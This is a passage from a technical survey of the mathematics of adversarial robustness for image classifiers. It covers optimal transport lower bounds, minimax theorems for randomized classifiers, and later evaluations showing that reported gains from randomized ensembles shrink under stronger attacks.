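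The last step draws a threshold t at random between 0 and 1 and labels x positive if the smoothed polynomial is at least t. A ball contains both labels only if t falls within the polynomial's range on that ball, which happens with probability at most the length of the range. Keeping the ranges short on average therefore keeps the expected boundary volume small. The algorithm draws t once, during training, so the finished classifier is deterministic.

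The running time is the main obstacle to using this method. The algorithm needs time of about d raised to the power 1/ε² to bring the adversarial risk within a constant multiple of Kε of the benchmark. With ε = 0.1, the exponent is about 100, before constants and logarithmic factors. The proof also relies on Gaussian inputs, and its extension to some similar distributions depends on an unproved assumption. PGD training runs on real photographs, but Lange and colleagues point out that it protects only against the kinds of attack that the trainer tried.

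## Optimal transport and the lowest possible error for two classes, 2019 to 2022

Adversarial training is hard to analyse largely because a network's loss is not convex in its weights. The problem is much simpler if the defender may use any measurable classifier. For two classes, the lowest possible adversarial risk then has an exact formula that depends only on how closely the classes can be paired. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) derived this formula in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* and used it as a benchmark for trained networks, which cannot do better than the best measurable classifier.

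### Pairing points from different classes

If a negative input x₀ and a positive input x₁ are at most 2ε apart, the attacker can move both to their midpoint. A deterministic classifier gives that point one label, so it misclassifies one of the two inputs. A randomized classifier does no better, because its error probabilities on the two moved inputs add up to 1.

We can get a bound for a whole distribution by pairing up all the data in this way. Let p₀ and p₁ be the distributions of the negative and positive inputs. A coupling π of p₀ and p₁ is a distribution over pairs (x₀, x₁) in which x₀ has marginal distribution p₀ and x₁ has marginal distribution p₁. There are usually many couplings, and we can choose whichever gives the best bound.

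If the classes are equally frequent, the adversarial risk of a classifier f is half the average, over the pairs, of the sum of its worst-case losses on x₀ and x₁. That sum is at least 1 whenever the two points are within 2ε of each other, so

$$R_\varepsilon(f)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,\Pr_{\pi}\big[d(x_0,x_1)\le 2\varepsilon\big].$$

The best coupling puts as much probability as possible on pairs within this distance. Equivalently, it minimizes a cost that is 1 for pairs further apart than 2ε and 0 for all others:

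$$D_\varepsilon(p_0,p_1)=\inf_{\pi}\ \Pr_{\pi}\big[d(x_0,x_1)>2\varepsilon\big].$$

Every classifier therefore has an adversarial risk of at least ½[1 − D_ε(p₀, p₁)].

D_ε is an optimal transport cost, the lowest total cost of moving one distribution onto another. Here a move of up to 2ε costs 0, and any longer move costs 1. When ε is 0, every move between distinct points costs 1, and D₀ is the total variation distance. When ε is positive, D_ε is not a distance. For example, if three distributions are concentrated at the points 0, 2ε and 4ε respectively, the cost from each to the next is 0, but the cost from the first to the last is 1.

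In the earlier example with negative points at 0, positive points at −1 and 1, and a budget of 1, every positive point is at distance 1 from the negative points. This is less than 2ε, so D_ε is 0 and the bound is 1/2, the value found earlier for unrestricted classifiers. With a budget below 1/2, the distance exceeds 2ε, so D_ε is 1 and the bound is 0.

### Strassen's theorem and the exact formula

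We still need a classifier that reaches the bound. Volker Strassen, the co-author of the theorem on capacities, had proved the necessary result in 1965. For a closed set A, let A^{2ε} be the set of all points within 2ε of A. Strassen's theorem states that

$$D_\varepsilon(p_0,p_1)=\sup_{A\ \text{closed}}\big\{p_1(A)-p_0(A^{2\varepsilon})\big\}.$$

The transport cost is at least this large because positive mass in A can pair at zero cost only with negative mass in A^{2ε}, and any excess adds to the cost. The theorem adds that this lower bound equals the cost for the worst set A.

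Each set A gives us a classifier. Label a point positive if it lies within ε of A, and negative otherwise. A positive input in A is then safe, because every point the attacker can move it to is still within ε of A. A negative input is in danger only if the attacker can move it to within ε of A, which requires it to start within 2ε of A. The adversarial risk is therefore at most

$$\tfrac12\big[1-p_1(A)+p_0(A^{2\varepsilon})\big].$$

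By choosing A well, we can bring this as close as we like to ½[1 − D_ε]. Together with the lower bound, this gives

$$\inf_f R_\varepsilon(f)=\tfrac12\big[1-D_\varepsilon(p_0,p_1)\big].$$

*Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) gave a shorter proof of the formula using Strassen's theorem. Bhagoji and colleagues had used a more general duality theorem for transport costs, and had also proved that some classifier attains the minimum.

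An attacker who must commit first can also use the best coupling. For every pair of points within 2ε of each other, the attacker moves both to their midpoint, where positive and negative mass then coincide. Any classifier is wrong on half of the paired mass, which again equals ½[1 − D_ε]. The max-min value is therefore at least as large as the min-max value, so the two are equal. The general proof that both players also have optimal strategies came later.

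### Unequal class frequencies

Now suppose negative inputs are T times as frequent as positive ones, with T at least 1. In their 2022 paper, Pydi and Jog extended Strassen's theorem to distributions with different total masses and obtained

$$\inf_f R_\varepsilon(f)=\frac{1}{T+1}\Big[1-\inf_{q\,\le\,Tp_0}D_\varepsilon(q,p_1)\Big].$$

Here q is a probability distribution that gives no set more than T times its probability under p₀. It describes the part of the negative class that we pair with the positive class. The whole expression is the largest probability mass that we can pair across the two classes within a distance of 2ε.

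For example, suppose three quarters of the data are negative and the budget is 1/2. All positive inputs are at 1, a tenth of the negative inputs are at 0, and the other negative inputs are far away. Since T is 3, q can have a probability of at most 0.3 at 0, so the lowest cost is 0.7 and the lowest adversarial risk is 0.3/4 = 0.075. The defender achieves this risk by labeling everything near 0 and 1 positive, which misclassifies only the negative inputs at 0, whose total mass is 0.075.

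### Two Gaussian classes

Suppose the classes are equally frequent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the negative class with mean −1 and the positive class with mean 1. For budgets ε up to 1, the lowest adversarial risk is Φ(−(1 − ε)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Pydi and Jog derive results like this by guessing a coupling and a classifier, then checking that the lower bound from the coupling equals the classifier's adversarial risk, which proves that both are optimal. For the coupling, we shift the negative class right by 2ε, which moves its mean to 2ε − 1. Its overlap with the positive class then has area 2Φ(−(1 − ε)). We can pair all of this mass by moves of exactly 2ε, so the adversarial risk of any classifier is at least Φ(−(1 − ε)). For the classifier, we use a threshold at zero. An attacker who moves every input by ε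 towards the other class changes the means to −(1 − ε) and 1 − ε, so the threshold has an error of Φ(−(1 − ε)) on each class.

| Budget ε | Lowest adversarial risk | Adversarial risk of a threshold at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| 0.5 | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.691 |

Up to a budget of 1, the shift and the threshold form an equilibrium in pure strategies. Against the threshold, a positive input can cause an error only if a move of ε to the left takes it below zero, and the shift always makes that move. The same holds for negative inputs in the other direction, so the attacker cannot cause more errors. Against the shift, the defender faces two normal distributions with equal variances and means on either side of zero. The best classifier, which picks the label with the higher density at each point, is again the threshold at zero.

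If the budget is above 1, shifting each class by the full budget would carry the classes past each other. The attacker does better by moving each class exactly 1, which makes the two distributions identical. Every classifier then has an error of 1/2, and the defender can guarantee this error by always giving the same label.

This case is also a counterexample to advice in Dohmatob (2020), *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*. Based on the transport formulas, Dohmatob suggests that practitioners replace adversarial training with ordinary training on data that has already been attacked. With a budget of 1.5, the threshold at zero does as well as any other classifier on the optimally attacked data, but its adversarial risk is 0.691. As in the coin example from statistics, a best reply to the worst distribution need not be robust.

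More familiar transport costs are of little use here. The usual solution on a line pairs the points in order, which moves every point by 2, so for any budget ε below 1 every pair is more than 2ε apart. Pydi and Jog also derive a lower bound from the 1-Wasserstein distance W₁, the smallest average distance that mass has to move. The bound is ½[1 − W₁/(2ε)]. In this example W₁ is 2, so the bound is positive only when ε exceeds 1.

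The optimal threshold stayed at zero for every budget up to 1 because the variances were equal. If both means are zero and the standard deviations are 2 and 1, the best classifier assigns inputs far from zero to the wider class. Pydi and Jog showed that its boundaries are at −m and m, where the density of the wider class at m + ε equals that of the narrower one at m − ε. The value of m rises from 1.36 without an attack to 2.35 with a budget of 0.5, which gives an adversarial risk of 0.455. Keeping the old boundaries under that attack would give an adversarial risk of 0.52, which is worse than always giving the same label.

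Bhagoji and colleagues found a similar effect with several features. Let the features be independent with variance 1 and means yμᵢ, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and each μᵢ is at least 0. If the attacker may change each feature by at most ε, the lowest adversarial risk is

$$\Phi\Big(-\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \max(\mu_i-\varepsilon,\,0)^2}\Big).$$

The best attack is the one in Balcan and colleagues' equilibrium, which cancels every feature whose mean is at most ε and reduces the others by ε. If two features have means 1 and 0.3 and ε is 0.5, the best classifier under attack ignores the second feature. Its error is 0.309 under attack and 0.159 without one. The classifier that is best without an attack uses both features, and its error is 0.337 under attack and 0.148 without one.

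### Why the space needs midpoints

The lower bound relied on a point halfway between x₀ and x₁, which some spaces lack. For example, a space may consist of only two points 1.5ε apart, with all negative inputs at one and all positive inputs at the other. The only possible move exceeds the attacker's budget, so a classifier can be right every time. But 1.5ε is less than 2ε, so D_ε is 0 and the formula gives a risk of 1/2.

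The guarantee for the classifier built from Strassen's theorem uses only the triangle inequality, which implies that two moves of at most ε cover a distance of at most 2ε. The guarantee therefore holds even in a space without midpoints, where the formula can overstate the lowest adversarial risk but never understate it.

The published versions treat this condition differently. Bhagoji and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the cost of a pair of inputs to 1 only if the attacker cannot move both to the same point. In the two-point space this cost is 1, and the formula correctly gives 0. Their version also covers attacks that are not defined by distance. The first paper by Pydi and Jog assumes a Hilbert space, a generalization of Euclidean space in which midpoints always exist.

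The 2022 paper by Pydi and Jog requires midpoints for its minimax theorems outside Euclidean space, but not for its theorem giving the formula for unequal frequencies. That theorem is false as stated, because the two-point space meets all its conditions and the formula fails there. The proof treats enlarging a set by 2ε as the same as enlarging it twice by ε. In the two-point space, enlarging a set containing one point by 2ε adds the other point, while enlarging it twice by ε adds nothing. The error does not affect the theorem in Euclidean space.

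Dohmatob counts a pair as free only if the points are within ε of each other, so the attacker can move one directly onto the other. This lower bound holds in any space but is weaker. For the Gaussian classes with a budget of 0.5, it gives Φ(−0.75), or 0.227, while the true minimum error is 0.309. Dohmatob remarks that the bound is exact in spaces with midpoints, but this example contradicts that, and an exact formula needs the 2ε threshold.

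Images satisfy the condition, apart from rounding, because the pixel-by-pixel average of two photographs is another image with permitted colour values.

### Matching finitely many points

We can compute the lowest adversarial risk exactly for a finite data set. Given n positive and n negative points, we build a bipartite graph by drawing an edge between each positive point and every negative point at most 2ε away. Each edge forces an error on at least one of its endpoints. A matching is a set of edges with no endpoints in common, so a matching with M edges forces at least M errors.

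The defender wants to give up on as few points as possible. Some classifier can be right about all the remaining points, whatever the attacker does, exactly when no two of them are joined by an edge. The defender therefore gives up the smallest set of points that contains at least one end of every edge, called a minimum vertex cover. The König–Egerváry theorem states that in a bipartite graph the smallest vertex cover has the same size as the largest matching, so the lowest adversarial risk on the data set is M/(2n), where M is the size of the largest matching. Bhagoji and colleagues note that for finite spaces their theorem is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem.

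Suppose the budget is 1, the positive points are at 0, 1 and 6, and the negative points are at 2, 7 and 12. The edges join 0 to 2, 1 to 2, and 6 to 7. The first two edges share the point at 2, so a matching can include only one of them, and the largest matching has two edges. Any classifier therefore makes at least two errors on the six points. Labelling everything below 9 positive and everything else negative gives exactly two errors, because it misclassifies the negative points at 2 and 7 and the attacker cannot cause any others. Randomizing would not help, because the pairing argument applies to randomized classifiers too.

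The computation is practical for thousands of points. Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the distance between every positive and every negative image, marked with a 0 or 1 whether each distance exceeded 2ε, and passed the resulting table to a standard matching routine. Dohmatob describes the same calculation as a linear program, which also handles points with different weights. The program's solution gives the attack plan as well as the bound.

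### Bounds on image data

Bhagoji and colleagues applied this method to three datasets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (photographs). From each they took 2,000 training images of class 3 and 2,000 of class 7. In most experiments they limited the Euclidean length of the adversary's change to an image, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. They compared the bounds with the error of networks trained and attacked using PGD on the same images.

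The table gives the budget beyond which this training no longer converged. The last column shows how much each pixel value would change, as a share of the full range, if the attacker spread that budget evenly.

| Data | Classes | Accuracy without an attack | Budget beyond which training failed | Even change per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | digits 3 and 7 | 99.9% | 3.8 | 14% |
| Fashion-MNIST | dresses and sneakers | 99.9% | 4.8 | 17% |
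| CIFAR-10 | cats and horses | 97% | 1.5 | 2.7% |

At smaller budgets the networks were somewhat robust, but their error was above the theoretical minimum on all three data sets. The gap grew with the budget and was widest on CIFAR-10. Judging by the bound, the cats and horses are better separated than the digits or the clothes, because an attacker needs a much larger budget to make them indistinguishable, but training failed at a much smaller budget on the photographs. PGD may also miss some successful attacks, so the true gap may be even wider.

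The networks were attacked on their own training images, so poor generalization to new images cannot explain the gap. Either these networks cannot represent a good enough classifier or training does not find one, and the bound does not show which. The optimal classifier may be little more than a list of the 4,000 images with a safe region around each, which might be of little use on new photographs.

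The bounds are much less informative when the limit applies to each pixel value separately. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the bound was 0 for almost every limit below half of the full pixel range. At half the range it jumps to 1/2, because the attacker can then turn every image into the same uniform grey.

Pydi and Jog also reported non-zero bounds from such calculations on these data sets and on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. A non-zero bound means that no classifier can be perfect under attack, even on its training images.

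### From a sample to the true distribution

A matching bound gives the exact minimum adversarial risk for the images in the sample, but it tends to underestimate the minimum for the true distribution, from which new images will come. The classifier that is best for the true distribution has, on average, the same adversarial risk on a random sample as on the distribution itself. The classifier that is best for the sample does at least as well on that sample, so the expected sample minimum is at most the true minimum.

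The sample minimum can be far below the true minimum. In the Gaussian example without an attack, the true minimum is 0.159. But two randomly drawn points almost never coincide, so the graph has no edges and the sample minimum is 0, however many points we draw. With a positive budget, the sample minimum approaches the true minimum as the sample grows, but Dohmatob points out that the number of samples needed to estimate the transport cost can grow exponentially with the dimension, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. A sample bound of 0 therefore does not show that a robust classifier exists for new images.

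A clearly positive bound is much more informative. Replacing one image in the sample changes the size of the largest matching by at most 1, so if the images are independent random draws, the sample minimum is seldom far above its expected value. With 2,000 images per class, a standard concentration inequality shows that the probability of the sample minimum exceeding the true minimum by more than 0.02 is at most about 4%. If the matching gave a bound of 0.10 on such a sample, we could be fairly confident that every classifier has an adversarial risk of at least 0.08 on new images from the same source.

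## The case for randomized classifiers, 2020 and 2021

With two classes, the optimal transport formula gives the lowest adversarial risk for both randomized and deterministic classifiers, so a defender who may use any measurable classifier gains nothing by randomizing. Yet Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, presented a proof that for any deterministic classifier, some mixture does better, also with two classes and almost no restrictions on the classifier. The results are compatible because the 2020 proof assumes that the attacker is penalized for every move.

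### An attacker who pays for each move

In the 2020 game, both classes can occur anywhere in the input space. The defender chooses a continuous score and labels each input by the sign of its score. A score of exactly 0 counts as an error for both classes. The attacker chooses a rule φ that sends each labelled input to a single point within distance ε, so the attacker cannot split mass. The attacker wants to maximize, and the defender to minimize,

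$$r(f,\varphi)-\lambda\,\Omega(\varphi),\qquad 0<\lambda<1,$$

where r(f, φ) is the error rate of f on the moved data and Ω(φ) is a penalty. Pinot and colleagues consider two penalties. The mass penalty is the share of the data that the attacker moves, and the norm penalty is the average distance of the moves. They motivate the mass penalty by the limited number of queries an attacker can send to a classifier.

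Under the mass penalty, a move that turns a right label into a wrong one gains the attacker 1 and incurs a penalty of λ, so it is always worth making. Any other move incurs the penalty and gains nothing. The best attack therefore moves only the correctly classified inputs that lie within ε of a point where the classifier would mislabel them. Under the norm penalty, the attacker moves the same inputs, because the paper assumes ε is below 1, but moves them only as far as the decision boundary.

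This behaviour rules out a pure equilibrium. For any classifier, the best attack moves all the positive data out of a thin strip just inside the positive region. It leaves the negative data there, since the classifier already mislabels them. The strip then contains only negative data, so the defender would do better to label it negative. The classifier is therefore not a best reply to the attack.

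The argument applies only when the attacker can reach a decision boundary, and a constant classifier has none. Suppose both classes have the same distribution over inputs and three quarters of the data are positive. A classifier that labels everything positive has an error rate of 1/4, and the attacker cannot raise it. No other classifier or mixture of classifiers has a lower error rate, even on unperturbed data. This is a pure equilibrium, so both theorems in the 2020 paper need an exception for such cases.

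Pinot and colleagues also conclude that the min-max value is always strictly higher than the max-min value. That does not follow from the lack of an equilibrium, because the two values can be equal without both players attaining them. Any gap must also be small when λ is small, because the mass penalty changes each payoff by at most λ. In the example with two Gaussian classes and a budget of 0.5, both values are 0.309 without the penalty, so they differ by at most λ with it.

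### How mixing helps against this attacker

The second theorem starts from a deterministic classifier f. The proof builds another classifier f′ that assigns the negative label to the strip of width ε inside f's positive region and agrees with f everywhere else. The mixture uses f with probability α and f′ with probability 1 − α, with α larger than both λ and 1 − λ.

In the Gaussian example, f is the threshold at zero and f′ is a threshold at 0.5, with λ = 0.2 and α = 0.85. The table gives the attacker's best payoff, after the penalty, for each input near the boundary.

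| Inputs | Against f alone | Against the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, between 0 and 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Positive, between 0.5 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative, between −0.5 and 0 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Negative, between 0 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.85 |

Mixing helps with the negative inputs because f′ labels them correctly in the strip. It also lets the attacker cause errors on positive inputs by moving them from just above 0.5 into the strip, but the attacker does not do this because the penalty of 0.2 exceeds the 0.15 probability of error. The attacker's payoff falls from 0.279 to 0.260.

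An attacker who faces no penalty would make the move, and against that attacker the mixture has an adversarial risk of 0.312, slightly worse than the 0.309 of the threshold at zero. The theorem's guaranteed benefit also shrinks as the penalty shrinks, because it equals (1 − α) times the share of the data in the last two rows, and 1 − α has to be smaller than λ.

### Removing the penalty

In 2021, Meunier and colleagues returned to the ordinary attacker, who faces no penalty, and allowed both players to randomize. Their three-point example has negative points at 0 and positive points at −1 and 1. An even mixture of f₁ and f₂ has an adversarial risk of 3/4, compared with 1 for either alone and 1/2 for a constant classifier.

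The attacker also has a reason to randomize. If the attacker always moved the negative points to 1, a defender who knew this could use f₁ alone, which labels them correctly there, and the error would fall to 1/2. Splitting the points evenly between −1 and 1 prevents the defender from doing this.

Earlier game models had restricted the players more than the 2021 game, in which the attacker may choose any perturbed distribution. In *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019), Perdomo and Singer studied a defender who randomizes over a given set of classifiers, and found that the attacker may have to randomize as well. Bose and colleagues also set up a zero-sum game in *Adversarial Example Games* (2020). Meunier and colleagues group it with models whose attackers have finitely many strategies or are parametric, meaning that a function with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network,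 generates the attacks. An average of two such attacks may need a larger network, so the set of available attacks need not be convex.

### The minimax theorem for randomized classifiers

Let Θ be the set of classifiers, which may be all the weight vectors of a neural network. The theorem of Meunier and colleagues makes three assumptions:

- every closed ball in the input space is compact, as in Euclidean space;
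- the loss lies between 0 and some fixed number M;
- for each classifier, the loss is upper semicontinuous in the input.

The 0-1 loss of a network with a continuous score meets the last condition if a score of 0 counts as an error for both classes. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so it meets the second condition only if we cap it. The theorem does not require Θ to be convex or compact. It states that

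$$\inf_{\mu}\ \max_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta,x,y)\big]\;=\;\max_{Q}\ \inf_{\mu}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta,x,y)\big],$$

where μ ranges over all probability distributions on Θ and Q over all perturbed distributions.

The proof first shows that the attacker's set of perturbed distributions is convex. Each distribution in the set comes from a plan that moves no mass further than ε. If the attacker follows one plan for a fraction t of the mass at each point and another plan for the rest, still no mass moves further than ε, and the result is the corresponding mixture of the two perturbed distributions.

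To prove compactness, we first show that one compact set holds nearly all the mass of every perturbed distribution. For any δ > 0, there is a compact set K that holds at least 1 − δ of the original mass. The points within ε of K also form a compact set, because closed balls are compact, and this larger set holds at least 1 − δ of the mass of every perturbed distribution. By Prokhorov's theorem, every sequence of perturbed distributions then has a subsequence that converges, in the sense that the average of every bounded continuous function converges.

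The limit must also be a perturbed distribution. By the same argument, the plans that produce the sequence have a convergent subsequence. Each plan uses only pairs of points that are at most ε apart and have the same label. The set of such pairs is closed, so the limiting plan also uses only these pairs.

The expected loss is linear in μ and in Q, since it is a double average of a bounded function. It is also upper semicontinuous in Q. To show this, we approximate M minus the average loss under μ from below by an increasing sequence of bounded continuous functions, whose averages converge along any convergent sequence of attacks. So if the expected losses of a convergent sequence of attacks approach v, the expected loss of its limit is at least v.

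Fan's theorem needs nothing more, because compactness and semicontinuity on one side are enough.

### Why the defender may have no optimal mixture

The attacker's guarantee from a given Q is the infimum of the expected loss over all μ. An infimum of upper semicontinuous functions is upper semicontinuous, so it has a maximum on a compact set. An optimal attack therefore always exists.

Meunier and colleagues prove that the defender has an optimal mixture if Θ is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in θ. Networks with unbounded weights violate the first condition, and the 0-1 loss can violate the second.

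Suppose half of the data are positive and spread evenly between 1 and 2, the other half are negative and sit at −1, and the attacker's budget is 1. The defender chooses a threshold t between 0 and 1, and an input exactly at the threshold counts as an error. The attacker can move the negative points only as far as 0, so any positive t classifies them correctly. The attacker can also move a fraction t of the positive points to or below the threshold. The adversarial risk is therefore t/2 for positive t, which approaches 0 as t does. At t = 0 the risk jumps to 1/2, because the negative points can then reach the threshold. The value of the game is 0, but no threshold or mixture of thresholds attains it.

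Counting ties as errors guarantees the attacker an optimal strategy but leaves the defender without one. A classifier that labels 0 negative and everything above it positive would make no errors here. If the defender has only finitely many classifiers to mix, the defender also has an optimal strategy, because the adversarial risk is then a continuous function of the mixing probabilities, which form a compact set.

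The theorem equates the max-min value with the best randomized adversarial risk, but it does not determine whether the best deterministic risk is higher. Meunier and colleagues note that when the classes are more than 2ε apart, a classifier that picks the class of the nearest data makes no errors under attack, so randomizing does not help. They also show that a defender with a convex loss and a convex set of parameters does not need to randomize, but cite earlier proofs that no convex loss is a good substitute for the 0-1 loss under attack. They leave open exactly when randomizing helps.

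### Learning the mixing probabilities

Suppose the defender has L trained classifiers and needs only to choose the probabilities p₁, …, p_L with which to use them. The adversarial risk on a data set is convex in these probabilities because it is an average of maxima of linear functions. The first algorithm of Meunier and colleagues starts with equal probabilities. In each round, it finds the worst attack on the current mixture and measures each classifier's error on the attacked data. It then lowers each probability in proportion to that error and projects the result back onto the set of valid probabilities.

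In the three-point example, suppose f₁ is chosen with probability 0.9 and f₂ with probability 0.1. The worst attack moves the negative points to −1, where f₁ has an error of 1 and f₂ an error of 1/2. With a step size of 0.4, the algorithm subtracts 0.4 and 0.2 from the probabilities and then adds 0.3 to both so that they sum to 1. The new probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, which are closer to the optimal even mix.

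After T rounds, the best mixture found so far is within

$$2\delta+\frac{2M\sqrt L}{\sqrt T}$$

of the optimum, where δ is the error in estimating the classifiers' losses under the worst attack. For two classifiers and the 0-1 loss, getting the second term down to 0.01 takes 80,000 rounds. A bigger obstacle is that finding the worst attack on a mixture is NP-hard in general, even for linear classifiers. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* had already proved a similar result for sets of classifiers that grow with the dimension of the data.

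The second algorithm replaces the maximum over the ε-ball with a smooth approximation. It takes m points u₁, …, u_m from the ball around each input and computes

$$\alpha\,\log\Big(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \exp\big(\bar\ell(u_j)/\alpha\big)\Big),$$

where ℓ̄(u) is the mixture's expected loss at u and α now stands for the amount of smoothing. If three points have expected losses of 0, 0.5 and 1, the formula gives 0.89 for α = 0.1 and 0.99 for α = 0.01, so it approaches the maximum as α shrinks. The smooth objective allows faster methods, whose error falls in proportion to 1/T² instead of 1/√T.

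The drawback is a sampling error, and the bound on it contains the factor e^(M/α). With M = 1, this factor is about 22,000 for α = 0.1 and e^1000 for α = 0.001. The image experiments use α = 0.001, where the bound is too large to give a useful guarantee.

Meunier and colleagues first tested the algorithms on artificial data that resemble the three-point example, with a negative cluster at the centre and a positive cluster on either side. The cluster centres were 3 apart. The best mixture of ten random linear classifiers beat the best single classifier among them only when the budget exceeded 2.

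### Reported gains on photographs

Pinot and colleagues turned their construction into a method called boosted adversarial training. It trains one network by adversarial training, attacks that network on the training images, and trains a second network on the attacked images without any further defence. The final classifier is a random mixture that uses the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with 0.2.

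On CIFAR-10, with each colour value changed by at most 8/255, the mixture had an accuracy of 0.55 under a version of PGD adapted to mixtures. A single adversarially trained network had 0.42. Without an attack, the mixture had 0.80 and the single network 0.83. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the accuracy under attack was 0.40 for the mixture and 0.26 for the single network.

Part of the difference comes from the choice of network. The network that scored 0.42 had the best accuracy on unattacked images, but the mixture was built on a more robust network that scored 0.46 by itself. A mixture built on the 0.42 network reached 0.52. Compared with the networks they were built on, the two mixtures therefore gained 0.09 and 0.10, not 0.13.

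Even that gain looks too large. An undefended network in the same experiments had an accuracy of 0 under attack. If an attacker can also fool the second network on every image, the mixture is right with probability at most 0.8 on the 46% of images where the first network withstands attack. On the other 54%, an attacker can fool the first network, so the mixture is right with probability at most 0.2. Its accuracy is then at most 0.46 · 0.8 + 0.54 · 0.2 = 0.476, below the reported 0.55.

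Meunier and colleagues reported a smaller gain from a different method. They trained all the networks together, each on attacks against the current mixture, and updated the probabilities as training went on. With the same budget on CIFAR-10, mixtures of two or more networks beat a single one by a little over one percentage point, with no loss of accuracy on unattacked images. Training took about four times as long for two networks and twelve times as long for four. Each result was the better of two runs, and the researchers warned against drawing precise conclusions.

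### Later evaluations

These accuracies are only as reliable as the attacks used to measure them, because a weak attack makes a classifier look robust. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag retrained mixtures with the 2020 method on five types of network and evaluated them with a stronger attack designed for mixtures. The table gives the mixtures' accuracies on CIFAR-10 with the same budget of 8/255.

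| Type of network | Single network, PGD | Mixture, adapted PGD | Mixture, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.2% | 59.3% | 44.6% |
| VGG-16 | 49.0% | 57.8% | 42.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |

Every mixture beat its single network on the older measure but did worse than it on the newer one. The same was true on CIFAR-100, on photographs of house numbers and on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. Mixtures of three networks trained by another method dropped from 43.4% to 14.9%.

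When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the mixing probabilities under the stronger attack, accuracy was always highest with all the weight on the first network, so the difference in attacks between columns does not make the comparison unfair. More computing time did not strengthen the older attack, adapted PGD. Repeating it from several random starting points raised the measured accuracy of the ResNet-20 mixture slightly, to 63.0%. Adapted PGD maximizes the networks' average cross-entropy, and an input with a high average cross-entropy may not cause many errors.

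Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that the evaluation method can overstate accuracy by 20 percentage points, more than the whole reported gain, but they did not test the original network behind the 0.55, which was of a larger type. Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025), in *Lattice Climber Attack*, extended the criticism to the 2021 experiments, which relied on a similar adaptation of PGD. In their tests on pairs of linear classifiers, the 2022 attack did better than adapted PGD in some cases and worse in others, so the lower accuracies in the table may still be too high.

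This removes most of the experimental support for these particular mixtures, but it doesn't contradict the minimax theorem, which concerns the best possible mixture and an exact worst-case attack. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues note that RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, excludes defences that randomize at test time because such defences often make attacks harder to find without making the classifier much more robust.

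### A guarantee from noise

A proved bound does not depend on the quality of the attack used for testing. Pinot and colleagues derived one in 2021 for a classifier m that adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each input value before choosing a label. With the noise, two inputs at a Euclidean distance of ε become two overlapping normal distributions, whose total variation distance is 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1. Nothing the classifier does afterwards can make them easier to tell apart. The probability of a wrong label therefore changes by at most this amount, and

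$$R_\varepsilon(m)\ \le\ R_0(m)+2\Phi\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\Big)-1 .$$

If the budget equals σ, an attack can add at most 0.38 to the error rate. More noise lowers this bound but tends to raise the error rate without an attack. On CIFAR-10, the reported accuracy is above 0.82 without an attack, and the guaranteed accuracy is 0.45 against changes of Euclidean length up to 0.5. The bound compares a noisy classifier under attack with the same classifier when it is not attacked, so a deterministic classifier might still do better.

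## Equilibria without randomization for two classes, 2021 to 2026

Meunier and colleagues proved their minimax theorem for a defender who may randomize, because Fan's theorem requires a kind of convexity that deterministic classifiers usually lack. For two classes and unrestricted classifiers in Euclidean space, Pydi and Jog used a different method to prove a stronger result, that the game has an equilibrium with a deterministic classifier. Around the same time, two other groups proved that some deterministic classifier attains the lowest adversarial risk. Researchers call such a classifier an adversarial Bayes classifier, after the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest error without an attack.

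### When adversarial risk is undefined

With two classes, we can describe a deterministic classifier by the set A of inputs that it labels positive. Let A^ε, the enlargement of A, be the set of all points within ε of some point in A. The attacker can cause an error on a negative input exactly when it lies in A^ε, and on a positive input exactly when it lies in the enlargement of the complement Aᶜ. If the classes have frequencies w₀ and w₁ and distributions p₀ and p₁, the adversarial risk is

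$$R_\varepsilon(A)=w_0\,p_0(A^\varepsilon)+w_1\,p_1\big((A^c)^\varepsilon\big).$$

This formula makes sense only if the enlarged sets have probabilities. Distributions usually assign probabilities to Borel sets, which are the sets built from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. Pydi and Jog show that for any positive ε, some Borel set has an enlargement that is not Borel. To enlarge a set A, we take all pairs (x, a) with a in A and x within ε of a, and keep only x. This is a projection, and the projection of a Borel set need not be Borel.

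Such projections still have a probability under every distribution if we complete the distribution by also giving probability 0 to every subset of a set with probability 0. Pydi and Jog therefore complete the distributions and require A to be a Borel set, which makes the adversarial risk well defined in Euclidean space and many more general spaces.

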